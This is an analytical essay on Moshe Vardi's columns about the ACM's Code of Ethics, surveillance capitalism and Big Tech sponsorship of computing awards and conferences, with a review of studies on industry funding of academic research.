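# Moshe Vardi on Big Tech money, the ACM and the ethics of academic computing

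## Vardi, the ACM and his early columns on social responsibility, 2018 to 2021

Moshe Vardi is a computer scientist at Rice University in Houston. He works on logic, automated reasoning and formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to check that hardware or software does what its designers intended. He was editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), from 2008 to 2017, and has been a senior editor since. In *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, a March 2023 interview in the magazine, he recalled that the ACM's chief executive, John White, asked him to co-sponsor a study of offshoring, published in 2006, and then recruited him as editor. Since 2018 he has often used his column, "Vardi's Insights", to ask what computing professionals owe the rest of society. From 2022 he also asked whether the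 ACM, their main professional body, can keep to its own code of ethics while it takes money from companies whose business he considers unethical.

### The ACM and its Code of Ethics

The ACM, founded in 1947, has about 100,000 members. It publishes research, runs conferences and gives the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Vardi described its structure in mid-2022 in *An Association of the Members, by the Members, for the Members*, when its annual expenses were close to $50 million. Members elect the leading officers, who are volunteers, and a paid chief executive runs the daily business with a professional staff.

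In mid-2018 the ACM adopted a new version of its Code of Ethics, the first update since 1992, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*. The Code begins, "Computing professionals' actions change the world." It then states that to act responsibly, computing professionals must consider the broader effects of their work, "consistently supporting the public good".

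It is less clear how far the Code binds anyone. ACM's *SIG Governing Board Minutes* (2018) record a meeting that October at which Vicki Hanson, then chief executive, told the heads of the society's special interest groups that the Code was "a set of talking points", not a list of prohibitions. It applied to ACM members, which makes it a standard for individuals. In March 2022 Vardi asked whether it has any bearing on the companies the society deals with. Company money was already an ordinary part of the society's life in 2018. At the October meeting Hanson also reported on a new ACM award, named for the computer designer Chuck Thacker, with money from Microsoft. Later that day someone recommended student competitions because it was easy to get a corporate sponsor for them.

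### CPSR and the task force

Vardi's January 2018 column was named after a defunct organisation, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). He later reused its text in a 2023 paper, *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*, where he likened himself to the hero of the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy who wins a series of battles on a computer and then learns that they were real. Computing had turned out to have real consequences too, and Vardi named three harms: the effect of automation on working-class people, the spread of fake news through social media, and a rise in teenage depression and suicide that a 2017 psychology paper attributed to smartphones.

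Vardi held academics responsible too. He wrote that much of what technology companies sell grew out of university research and that universities educated the people who build it, so anyone in the profession is "part of Tech". In the 2023 interview, he said that a listener approached him after a talk on automation and jobs and advised him to stop giving such talks because they would be bad for funding. He could not remember who the listener was, and he did not say whose funding was at stake. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that he had personally experienced how concern about money can discourage candour.

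CPSR was the precedent he had in mind. Vardi said it was formed in response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of 1983 for a shield against Soviet missiles, but the group was a little older than that. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, traced it to a mailing list that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory started in 1981 because they were worried about computers and nuclear war. The members argued mainly as experts, saying that the government should not build the shield because nobody knew how to write software reliable enough for it.

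CPSR's members were also arguing against their own field's main funder, since military money dominated American computer science in those years. Finn and DuPont relate that some members lost opportunities as a result and that a major computing conference refused the group a booth. They count a "willingness to question their profession's economic self-interest" among early CPSR's distinguishing traits. This is closer to Vardi's later quarrel with the ACM than anything he drew from the example in 2018, when he praised CPSR's foresight about the issues but did not discuss its relation to funders. The group's later history is also relevant to the quarrel. CPSR ran short of money around 1990, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, began paying for much of its work. CPSR moved towards civil liberties and adopted some of Silicon Valley's optimism about the growth of information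 technology. Finn and DuPont also point to the end of the Cold War and changes of leadership, so the new funder does not fully explain the shift.

CPSR dissolved in 2013. The Public Sphere Project's notice, *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, observed that hundreds or thousands of other groups now worked on the same problems, and that the age of the participatory membership organisation was apparently over. Vardi took up the first point but saw the number of groups as a problem, arguing that it left the people who make the technology without a coherent voice. The ACM had policy committees in the United States and Europe, a code of ethics and a seat in the Partnership on AI, but he called these efforts "dispersed" and said they "lack coordination". He wanted one central body inside the ACM to lead them. He did not discuss whether a society with a large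 staff, a publishing business and corporate donors could speak as freely as a volunteer group.

The ACM's leaders responded by asking Vardi to convene a task force on how the society could become a leading voice on social responsibility. He presented its recommendations to the Executive Committee in April 2019. Three years later, he wrote that the answer had been "a thundering silence".

The recommendations do not seem to be public, and the ACM does not seem to have given its own account of the episode. That leaves Vardi's account, which is short and comes from an interested party, so it is hard to say whether the committee ignored good proposals, found them too costly, or thought it was already acting on them. There is some reason to consider the last possibility, because the ACM set up a global Technology Policy Council in July 2019, three months after the presentation. Cherri Pancake,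 the society's president at the time, announced it in a letter in Communications of the ACM under the heading "Taking Responsibility for Technology We Create", and said that it would bring a global perspective to the social and ethical challenges of technology. That sounds like part of what Vardi had asked for in 2018. But Pancake did not mention the task force, and a council that writes policy bulletins has a narrower role than a body to coordinate all of the ACM's work on social responsibility.

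Vardi attributed the silence to inertia, quoting an old saying that everyone wants change but no one wants to change. He did not suggest that sponsors had pressured anyone, and nothing else on record suggests it either.

### Ethics or law

The public argument about technology changed between the request for a task force and its report. In March 2018, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had collected the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent and used it for political purposes. The Boston Globe declared that the scandal proved computer science faced an ethics crisis. Universities hurried to launch courses on computing and ethics, and by October the New York Times was reporting on the idea that companies should appoint chief ethics officers.

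Critics saw the affair as more than one firm's misconduct because gathering such data was already Facebook's ordinary business. The social scientist Shoshana Zuboff had named that business "surveillance capitalism" in 2014. Vardi defines it as an economic system that turns personal data into a commodity, "with the core purpose of profit-making". A company gives a service away, records what its users do, and sells advertisers the chance to target the people most likely to respond. With more data, it can target ads more accurately and earn more money.

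*Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?* (Vardi, 2019) rejected the talk of an ethics crisis, perhaps surprisingly after his CPSR column. Vardi began with the Ford Model T, which went into production in 1908 and brought car crashes with it. Crashes now kill more than a million people a year, yet the fatality rate has been falling for over a century. Safer cars, safer roads, driving licences and drunk-driving laws brought it down, not ethics training for drivers.

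He then applied the lesson to the internet. Users expect information to be free, so companies make their money from targeted advertising, which requires them to collect personal data. Vardi saw "a direct line" from this model to Cambridge Analytica. But the model is also enormously profitable, and he thought companies were unlikely to give it up over ethical qualms, even after Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had attacked the trade in personal data. The trouble with surveillance capitalism, in his words, was "not that it is unethical, but that it is completely legal in many countries". He argued that no one can reasonably ask a for-profit company to give up a lawful and lucrative business. He therefore thought it "misguided" to call the companies unethical, and argued that a society that finds the model offensive should pass laws against it.

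Vardi still saw a role for ethics. He pointed out that people ban the trade in human organs because they find it repugnant, but it is the ban that stops the trade. He agreed with the industry's standard objection that regulation stifles innovation, but said that regulation is meant to discourage certain kinds of innovation. It also encourages other kinds, he said, as when rules pushed car makers to build safer and more efficient vehicles. He granted that regulation is a blunt instrument that can do unforeseen damage. He concluded that computing had "a public policy crisis".

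The argument holds on its intended point. A course in ethics will not change what a company earns from advertising, and a firm that gives up the revenue alone may lose it to a rival. The car analogy is weaker than it looks, because drivers are the users of cars, while the critics of 2018 wanted to reach engineers and executives, who correspond to Ford's staff. The fall in road deaths does not settle whether an engineer at Ford had duties beyond the law. Vardi's own remark that the industry had lobbied successfully against legislation for decades raises another difficulty. If companies can hold off the law, waiting for it leaves them as they are, and their profits help fund the lobbying that delays it.

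Vardi's column was about companies and governments. He did not discuss what a professional society should do in the meantime or whose money it should accept, and those questions remain open even if he was right that law is the remedy. He argued that the ethics of surveillance capitalism were beside the point, without quite saying that it was ethically acceptable. He later retracted part of this in a column titled "I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis", which theodp excerpted for the technology site Slashdot in *Communications of the ACM Asks*.

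### Whose society is it?

By 2020 Vardi had turned from the companies to the ACM's constitution. According to the contents page of the March issue of Communications of the ACM, he proposed that the society's purpose must be "to advance the science and profession of computing for the public good". The ACM's history page says the constitution commits the society to advancing information technology while "serving both professional and public interests", which was still the text in 2025. This wording gives the two interests equal weight, as if they never conflicted. Vardi's phrase "for the public good" would have put the public first and brought the constitution into line with the opening of the Code.

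The ACM's interests had already diverged from those of many of its members. In December 2019 it joined more than 135 publishers and societies in a letter urging President Trump to drop a possible order that would have made papers from federally funded research free to read immediately. Many ACM members wanted that free access and were furious about the letter. Vardi gave his explanation of the conflict in "The Agency Trilemma and ACM", which Communications of the ACM published in May 2021.

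A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on another's behalf has interests of their own, as a company's managers may have against its shareholders. Vardi argued that the ACM has two sets of agents, its elected officers and its paid staff, who both act for the members. The staff worry, with reason, about losing the subscription income that helps pay for magazines, awards and conferences. The officers are supposed to counter this by representing the members, but they are volunteers with other jobs who typically serve two years, while the staff work full time and stay. The staff know more, and Vardi thought this gave them more power. He suggested longer terms for officers, more say for them in operations, and a stronger chief executive, since that post usually goes to someone from computing.

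Communications of the ACM ran a rebuttal, *In Response to 'Vardi's Insights'*, on the next page. In it Pancake, by then past president, wrote that volunteers had discussed and approved each step towards open access since 2016, so the policy did not show a gap between members and staff. She denied that her letter to the White House in January 2020 had been a retraction. She said the ACM did oppose the order and regretted only that the final wording had stressed commercial publishers' interests. The Council's vote of June 2020, she wrote, had only sped up a transition already under way.

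The documents don't fully support either of them. On the day of Pancake's letter, the ACM (2020) said in a notice that it "regrets having signed", which is stronger than regret about wording and close to what Vardi reported. In *Final Update*, Aldritch, Sittampalam and Rand (2020) gave supporters of their open-access petition the text of the Council's resolution. The Council adopted "the goal" of opening the ACM's digital library within five years, provided that the society could afford it. That is more tentative than the "five-year transition" Vardi described, and the petitioners complained about the leeway it left. Andrew Chien, the magazine's editor-in-chief, agreed with Vardi in an added note that the interests of members, staff and officers do not always align.

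The whole exchange concerned open access. Neither Vardi nor Pancake mentioned corporate sponsors, so her reply is not the ACM's answer to his later charge. A society that depends on a source of income has staff whose job is to protect it, and its officers may sign a letter that many members find indefensible. Dependence on company money could have the same effect, though the publishers' letter is not evidence that it has.

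Vardi also worried that young professionals saw no need to join the ACM. Hanson reported in 2018 that only 13% of its graduate student members and 2% of its undergraduates went on to professional membership, which supports Vardi's concern. The society had launched a Future of Computing Academy in January 2017 to bring in younger people and new ideas, but the Council dissolved it effective September 2021. Vardi could find no announcement apart from a blog post by the academy's own leaders, and he attributed the decision to the same reluctance to change that his task force had met. Jim Larus, the current editor-in-chief of Communications, made a similar complaint in a July 2026 editorial that Computational Complexity's *Wither/Whither the ACM* (2026) quotes. He wrote that the ACM had turned from a professional society into "a professional publisher", and he called on the members to decide what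 kind of organisation they want.

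## The March 2022 column and its argument

Three years after he rejected talk of an ethics crisis, Vardi turned to the ACM's dealings with technology companies. He began *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, his column in the March 2022 issue of Communications, by remarking that everyone in computing was promoting ethics. The Vatican had issued the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which some technology companies endorsed. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, had given millions of dollars to set up an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. Google had declared its commitment to responsible AI. The ACM had started asking people who nominate or endorse candidates for its awards to vouch for the candidates' conduct.

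Vardi thought the companies were putting up a "façade of ethical behavior" in front of an unethical business. He did not number his points, but his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The ACM Code of Ethics asks computing professionals to support the public good consistently.
2. Surveillance capitalism is legal and very profitable, but it does not support the public good, and it is therefore unethical.
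3. AI makes this business work. Machine learning matches advertisements to user profiles. Companies also use it to moderate social media, with the main aim of keeping users engaged and so selling more advertising.
4. Computing's biggest problem is therefore the business model that AI serves, more than any fault in AI itself, though Vardi granted that machine bias is a serious issue.
5. The ACM keeps ties with companies that live by this model and hardly discusses them.
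6. Nominators must now attest that a candidate has not violated the Code, so the ACM has to decide how the Code applies to people who lead these companies.

### Is the business unethical?

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Vardi asserted more than he argued for. In 2019 he had thought it misguided to call the companies unethical, but in the column he wrote that it would be "extremely difficult to argue" that surveillance capitalism supports the public good. That puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it does.

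To support his argument, Vardi cited Zuboff's warning that a society can have democracy or surveillance, but not both. He also compared personal data to grains in a heap. Each fact a user gives away is trivial, but a company that collects enough of them knows a great deal about that user. He thought influence accumulates in the same way, through many small nudges whose combined effect users do not notice, and he offered the Cambridge Analytica scandal as proof.

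The comparison works better for data than for influence. Cambridge Analytica obtained the data, but that does not show how many people it persuaded. A defender of the business would also point out that advertising pays for search engines, maps and email, including for people who could not easily afford a subscription. Vardi did not weigh these benefits. He could have replied that advertising without personal data might pay for the same services, in which case surveillance adds little for the public. That would be a good reply if such advertising brought in enough money. The column gives readers who do not already agree with Zuboff little reason to accept step 2.

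Step 4 is a ranking, but Vardi did not compare surveillance capitalism with the other harms he had worried about in 2018. The later steps do not depend on the ranking. If the business is unethical at all, a society with this Code must justify accepting money from it.

The argument also applies only to companies that depend on targeted advertising, chiefly Google and Meta, and not to corporate donors in general. The ACM has other donors, and Vardi's six steps contain no objection to a gift like the one from Infosys, an Indian IT services company. Infosys's endowment funds the $250,000 ACM Prize in Computing, according to the University of Waterloo's *Cheriton School of Computer Science alum Matei Zaharia receives 2025 ACM Prize*.

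### Google and the Turing Award

Vardi's main example of a tie was the Turing Award, which he said was "now accompanied" by a $1 million prize with Google's support. That arrangement was more than seven years old. Google and Intel had jointly funded a $250,000 prize since 2007, as the New York Times reported in *Google Lifts the Turing Award Into Nobel Territory* (2014). Intel then withdrew, and Google took over the full cost and quadrupled the prize, making it level with a Nobel Prize. The ACM announced the change on 13 November 2014, starting with that year's award. Communications, which Vardi edited at the time, reported it under the headline *ACM's Turing Award Prize Raised to $1 Million*.

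Google still funds the Turing Award. In March 2026 the ACM gave the 2025 award to Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard, two founders of quantum information science. Its press release, reprinted in The Quantum Insider's *ACM A.M. Turing Award Honors Charles H. Bennett and Gilles Brassard* (2026), credits Google with funding the award. The HLF Foundation's *Congratulations to 2025 ACM A.M. Turing Award Recipients* quotes Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, as saying that Google was "proud to support" it.

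Vardi objected to the association with Google and to the lack of any discussion of it. He did not suggest that Google has any influence over who wins. The ACM could survive without Google's gift, since a million dollars is about 2% of its annual expenses. The award is older than Google and had the same standing when it paid a quarter as much. But Intel's departure shows that a funder can leave, and if Google left too, the ACM would have to find another donor, pay for the prize from its own funds or cut it. That gives the ACM's leaders a motive to stay on good terms with Google. Vardi did not address whether they have ever acted on it.

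### Gebru, Mitchell and FAccT

Vardi saw only one exception to the ACM's silence, its Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where researchers study the social effects of algorithms. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in March 2021 after the well-known researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell left the company.

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together. In 2020 they wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the risks of large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. They warned that the models could harm marginalised groups, and argued that problems in a data set too large to document stay hidden and cannot be corrected. Vardi says Google's management asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of all the Google co-authors. She left in December 2020; she says Google fired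 her, but Google maintains that she resigned. Many employees protested against what they called "unprecedented research censorship". VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) described how some outside researchers refused to review Google's papers. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021.

Gebru had co-founded FAccT, Mitchell was one of its program chairs that year, and the conference had just accepted the disputed paper. Michael Ekstrand, who helped run its sponsorship, said in VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* that the executive committee had decided Google's sponsorship in 2021 would not be in the community's best interests and would impede the conference's strategic plan. In Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts' exit*, he described the suspension as a "pause"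 while the organisers revisited their policy.

Vardi took the affair as a sign of "unsustainable tension" inside companies that profit from surveillance while employing people to study ethics. The affair does not fit his argument very well, because the paper was about language models rather than advertising, and Ekstrand did not mention personal data or Google's business model. FAccT was reacting to Google's treatment of two of its organisers. The affair is better evidence that companies restrict what their own researchers publish, and it may not have been an isolated case. VentureBeat also cited a Reuters report in which someone who had co-written another Google paper complained of "deeply insidious" edits by the company's lawyers. But a conference sponsor does not have an employer's power to dismiss researchers or hold back their papers.

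Despite the suspension, DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, remained a sponsor in 2021. Klaudia Jaźwińska pointed this out in Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding*, which she wrote in the same month as Vardi's column. For the 2022 conference, FAccT's steering committee voted to reject sponsorship from Google and Meta, but the conference accepted $75,000 each from DeepMind and Amazon.

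In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, which FAccT commissioned, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) found that companies provided 71% of the $365,000 the conference raised from sponsors in 2022. Sponsorship covered nearly half of the conference's $786,500 in costs, while registration fees brought in only $187,000. Barocas and Hildebrandt suspected that the committee would tend to reject only companies with recent bad press, even when other sponsors had much in common with them. Google and DeepMind, for example, had the same owner.

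Even so, Barocas and Hildebrandt advised against detailed criteria for choosing sponsors. They thought the criteria would be hard to apply, and that a company that met them could present its acceptance as an endorsement. They preferred a plain statement that taking money does not imply approval, and a rule that no sponsor should provide more than 20% of the sponsorship. They also found that 18 of the 72 steering committee members had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences. Seven of the 18 had ties to Microsoft, including Barocas, who worked at Microsoft Research. The review acknowledges his conflict of interest.

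FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* now includes the statement about approval. Sponsors have no say over papers, speakers or prizes, and they pay into a general fund without choosing how the organisers spend it, a rule that already applied to the 2021 conference. If two members of the steering committee object to a sponsor, the committee votes, and the sponsor is accepted unless a majority opposes it. The most expensive sponsorship costs $75,000 and includes thanks from the stage, a large logo, up to eight free registrations and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them.

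The conference has since gone back to accepting sponsorship from the largest companies. The sponsors named in ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) were Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences, Sony, TikTok and a body called Trustworthy Data Science & Security. Meta had returned within three years of being rejected. Google merged DeepMind with its own AI laboratory in 2023, so the distinction FAccT once drew between Google and DeepMind no longer means much.

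In *Taking Stock at FAccT*, Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) describe an online poll from the summer of 2025 in which 128 people voted on statements about the conference. The poll found no consensus on how much corporate funding is appropriate. One statement proposed reducing sponsorship to a minimum by ending financial support for attendees; 3% agreed and 72% disagreed. That result is better evidence of support for travel grants than of support for sponsors, since someone could dislike Meta's money and still not want poorer students to lose financial support. The voters were volunteers, equal in number to about 6.5% of the conference's main Slack channel, so they may not be typical.

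### Candidates who run companies

In step 6, Vardi turns from the ACM's donors to individuals. Under the award rule, nominators and endorsers must attest that, to the best of their knowledge, the candidate "has not committed any action that violates" the Code or the ACM's core values. Vardi asked, but did not answer, how this applies to the officers and technical leaders of companies whose business he considers unethical.

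It is a good question, partly because it avoids the objection that the Code binds people and not companies. Executives are people, and they make the decision to build a business on personal data. If step 2 is right, a nominator could not honestly sign the attestation for the executives who made that decision.

It is much less clear who else would fail the test. A chief executive chooses the business model, but a research director may only have improved the machine learning behind it, and a widely admired database engineer may have had no say in what data the company stored. The ACM could avoid the problem by reading the rule narrowly, as a check for personal misconduct such as plagiarism or harassment. The leaders of any lawful company would then normally pass, but the ACM would be judging how candidates treat their colleagues and ignoring how their work affects everyone else. The opening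 of the Code is about those effects, so the narrow reading is hard to defend from the text.

### From ties to influence

Vardi ended by calling for "difficult and nuanced conversations" about ethics, corporate behaviour and professional responsibility. He did not ask the ACM to give up Google's money or say on what terms it could properly keep it. The column is enough to support his modest call for discussion, because a society can reasonably discuss its donors before anyone has shown that they do harm.

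Vardi's claim that the ACM community had hardly discussed them was close to right. Jaźwińska found that a few ACM conferences on equity and law had adopted funding policies or planned to debate them. But a year later, Barocas and Hildebrandt could find no sponsorship policy at the ACM's main conference on human-computer interaction, which is far larger.

The stronger conclusion that the ties compromise the ACM's independence needs a further premise, that the ACM's leaders make some decisions differently because they want to keep the money. To support this, Vardi would have needed to identify a decision in which a sponsor had a stake and give some reason to think the ACM would otherwise have decided differently. He did neither. The silence he complained of is what one would expect if the ACM's leaders feared losing Google, but also if they thought the money harmless or had never considered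 the question. Vardi himself had attributed the earlier silence that met his task force to inertia.

Sponsors could also have influence without anyone at the ACM giving way to them. Jaźwińska argued that companies help set the agenda by choosing which conferences to fund, because funding raises the standing of work they find useful and affects who submits papers and attends. She did not claim that companies decide which papers conferences publish. Her argument depends on a separate premise, that researchers change what they study in response, and her evidence for it was thin. She cited the rejection of a critical paper on the values of machine learning research by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference outside the ACM that rejects most submissions. Like Vardi, she did not ask conferences to refuse company money.

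The column is more persuasive as a complaint that sponsorship gives companies legitimacy, which Barocas and Hildebrandt count among its risks. Google may gain respectability from having its name beside computing's highest honour even if it never influences a decision. This argument assumes only that accepting a gift suggests some approval of the giver. FAccT denies this in its policy, but it also offers sponsors public thanks and a large logo, and companies would have less reason to pay for these if they did nothing for their reputations.

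None of this is much evidence about research grants. The Munich institute is the only academic recipient of company money in the column, and Vardi mentioned it as an example of companies promoting ethics. He did not claim that the gift had affected anyone's research. A professor whose laboratory depends on a Google grant may have more to lose by criticising the company than the ACM does, but Vardi did not make that argument in 2022.

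## Replies and the evidence on industry money, 2022 onwards

Vardi's question reached the candidates for the ACM's presidency within weeks. The society held an election in the spring of 2022, and both candidates, Joseph Konstan and Yannis Ioannidis, agreed to answer questions from anyone in computing, including non-members. Vardi was one of three moderators who collected and edited the questions, according to Matthews, Oliver and Vardi (2022), in *Ask the Candidates for ACM President!*

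### The candidates and the Code

One question was whether surveillance capitalism violates the Code and, if so, what the candidates might change about the ACM's relationships. According to *20 Questions for ACM Presidential Candidates, Joe Konstan and Yannis Ioannidis* (2022), people submitted their questions anonymously, so Vardi may have had nothing to do with this one, although it closely follows the March column. It received two votes, while the most popular question, on whether authors should get a share of the ACM's income from downloads, received 22. Members may still have cared about surveillance capitalism, because questions about membership, the digital library and the future of conferences also received four votes or fewer.

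Konstan (2022), in *ACM Presidential Q&A Round 1*, answered that he was "honestly not sure". He had grown up in the United States believing that most uses of data are acceptable if people know about them and consent. He thought someone raised in Europe would probably set a higher standard for consent, and someone from East Asia might give more weight to people's collective rights. He said he would therefore consult the ACM's Technology Policy Council and its ethics committee.

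Konstan then pointed out that the Code applies to computing professionals, not business models. The people who design or build a business can violate it, and the ACM can sanction those who are members. He thought the ACM should intercede if a company coerced its staff into violating the Code. If that failed, the ACM could refuse the company's sponsorships, naming opportunities and institutional membership.

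Konstan was right about the text of the Code, but his distinction does not excuse the companies' leaders, whom Vardi had already asked about. Konstan also included anyone who takes part in "designing, implementing, or otherwise facilitating" such a business, which covers ordinary engineers, whom Vardi had not mentioned.

A company coerces nobody if its leaders like the business model and its engineers are happy to build it. Under Konstan's test, the ACM could keep taking that company's money even after deciding that all of these people were violating the Code. Coercion is therefore a poor test for choosing sponsors, though it is a sensible one for deciding when the ACM should step in to protect employees.

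In *ACM Presidential Q&A Round 2*, Konstan (2022) was asked what the ACM had learned from the controversial choice of the 2020 Turing Award winner. He replied that people judge a society by those it honours, so it should consider a candidate's conduct and reputation as a whole. He worried that the new attestation for nominators would become "another checkbox". His standard is broader than a check for personal misconduct, but his examples were discriminatory comments and actions, and he did not apply it to business decisions.

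### A task force on the Code

The ACM (2022) announced on 27 May that Ioannidis, a professor of informatics at the University of Athens, had won the election. In his first letter as president, *To the Members of ACM*, he praised the Code but regretted that the ACM had no means of educating professionals about it. He promised campaigns, special events and a hotline for ethical advice, but did not mention sponsors.

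Ioannidis came closer to Vardi's question in February 2023, when he announced ten task forces in a column for Communications of the ACM. They were to deal with issues that he and the members had raised during the election. One was to look for ways to promote the Code and to investigate how a code for individuals "may become relevant to companies and other legal entities". He wanted all ten reports by early autumn.

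The work went slowly and the aim became narrower. When Ioannidis asked members for a second term in *ACM Statement*, he summed up the task force's purpose as "Actionalize the Code principles", with no reference to companies. According to ACM's *SGB Meeting* (2024), he told the heads of the special interest groups that November that the task force was still preparing to start and that its subject was now ethics in daily professional practice. Its report had been due more than a year earlier. The task forces on finances, membership and regional offices were just beginning. Crick (2026), in *New role*, described Ioannidis as the outgoing president in May 2026, so for at least 21 months of his four years in office, no one had taken up the idea of applying the Code to companies.

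Ioannidis also said at the November meeting that the ACM would publish aggregate data on violations of the Code, with anonymised examples. Those examples could show whether the ACM has ever treated a business decision as a violation.

### Who pays for the conferences

Vardi's column had no figures on how far computing conferences depend on technology companies. Klaudia Jaźwińska collected some for Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, the first of her two posts in March 2022. She cited Vardi with approval, although she was mainly worried about research and his column was about the ACM.

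Jaźwińska took the 25 leading computer science conferences, ranked partly by how often researchers cite their papers, and searched their websites for sponsors from 2019 to 2021. The ACM organised six of the 25. She ranked the sponsors by how many of the conferences they had supported. The top ten included Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, but no non-profit organisation, no government science agency and no sponsor from outside the United States and China.

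The National Science Foundation, the main public funder of academic computing research in the United States, was the only non-corporate body among the most frequent and generous sponsors. It supported 11 meetings of five conferences, typically with $15,000 to $25,000, while the top corporate sponsors often gave more than $50,000. In 2021, a company that gave at least $50,000 to CHI, the ACM's main conference on human-computer interaction, would have received 34 benefits. Benefits for top sponsors typically included private meeting rooms, advertising and access to databases of attendees interested in jobs.

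These figures show that the large companies sponsor many conferences, but not how much of the conferences' income they provide. Many conferences do not publish the amounts, and others give only a range. A platinum sponsor of the 2021 database conference SIGMOD/PODS could have given anything from $16,000 to $31,999. The NSF plays only a small part in sponsorship, but it mostly supports researchers through grants, which they can spend on travel to conferences.

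Jaźwińska wrote in a note that technology companies "largely funded" many of the ACM's conferences. A commenter signing as "Less Cynical" suspected this was false, because registration fees are large, and suggested she meant a large part of the sponsorship money. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, replied that every conference he had been involved with covered its core costs from registration fees. He said company money went to things like student travel grants, which the organisers could reduce or drop.

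That was not true of FAccT, where sponsors paid nearly half of the costs in 2022. If these cases are typical, the conferences that examine technology companies most critically may be the least able to do without those companies' money.

In her second post for Princeton CITP, Jaźwińska proposed that conferences decide in advance what conduct they would not accept from a sponsor. She wanted them to publish each sponsor's name, contribution and benefits early enough for speakers to withdraw, as several did from a UCLA conference in 2021 over Koch Foundation money. She also wanted organisers to keep any one company from being over-represented, discuss funding openly at the conference and look for money from outside the industry. Most of these measures are cheap, and a conference could adopt them without first proving that sponsors influence anyone. Publishing the amounts would also have settled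 much of the argument about how far conferences depend on companies.

### What would show influence

Dietterich mainly objected that Jaźwińska had presented no evidence of "actual 'control' of the research agenda". He was right about her data, since a list of sponsors does not show that anyone has changed their work.

To find out whether money changes what researchers study, one would have to follow them before and after they receive it, ideally alongside similar researchers who applied and got nothing. Without that comparison, a company that funds people already working on its favourite problems would seem to have steered them there. To find out whether money changes findings, one would compare funded and independent studies of the same question.

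Disclosure matters for both tests. If researchers do not report money from a company, their papers are counted as independent, and any real difference between the groups looks smaller than it is.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) cites research that found that symposia sponsored by the tobacco industry, for example on second-hand smoke, were skewed and of poorer quality than others. Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable evidence for technology companies, so they relied on an analogy with tobacco and a count of professors' financial ties.

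### The Grey Hoodie study

The analogy begins in 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies bought a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 had spent more than $130 million, mostly on work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine is addictive. The Abdallas saw a parallel in technology companies, which began paying for research and institutes on AI ethics as their reputations declined. They named their study after Project Whitecoat, a tobacco campaign to recruit sympathetic scientists.

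The Abdallas acknowledged that the comparison had limits. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' internal documents, but nothing similar has happened to technology companies, so the Abdallas did not claim that these companies set out to distort research. They also acknowledged that most people think technology has done more good than harm. They kept the analogy partly because colleagues had been defensive about conflicts of interest and engaged more critically once tobacco came up. The analogy may be an effective way to get attention, but people's disgust at tobacco companies is not evidence that Google distorts research.

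For the count, the Abdallas looked up 267 research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They listed 14 companies as Big Tech, including IBM, Intel and Uber, and recorded whether each professor had ever received a grant or award from one of them. They also recorded any financial tie at all, including a company scholarship during graduate study or a past job or internship. Many professors' websites had too little information to tell.

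| Group | Professors | Direct funding, where known | Any financial tie, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Jaźwińska wrote in her first post that 84% of computer science professors receive at least some industry funding. The number probably comes from the Abdallas' 125 of 148, which is the same percentage. But their figure doesn't measure how many computer science professors take industry money. It includes people whose only tie was an internship years earlier, leaves out 119 professors whose history was unknown, and covers four elite universities that the Abdallas themselves said were not typical. Professors known to have received direct funding at any point made up 29% of the full 267.

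Professors who worked on AI in general were just as likely to have had direct funding as those who wrote ethics papers, so the figures give no sign that companies singled out ethicists for grants. The ethics group was also small, which makes its 97% an uncertain estimate.

Missing information was the Abdallas' biggest obstacle, and in the first version of the study they urged every researcher to publish a complete funding record. They disclosed that Mohamed Abdalla had interned at Google and received money from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute that gets about a third of its funding from industry. He wrote the study even though he has a tie to Big Tech by their broader measure.

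### Company money in published papers

Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined highly cited papers from leading machine learning conferences and found that nearly 80% of those from 2018 and 2019 had a corporate tie, through either an author's employer or funding, as Jaźwińska reported for Princeton CITP. These ties were more common among the most cited papers. Birhane and colleagues argued that the field's leading values, such as performance, generalisation and efficiency, may help Big Tech reach its goals and may suppress values such as justice and inclusion.

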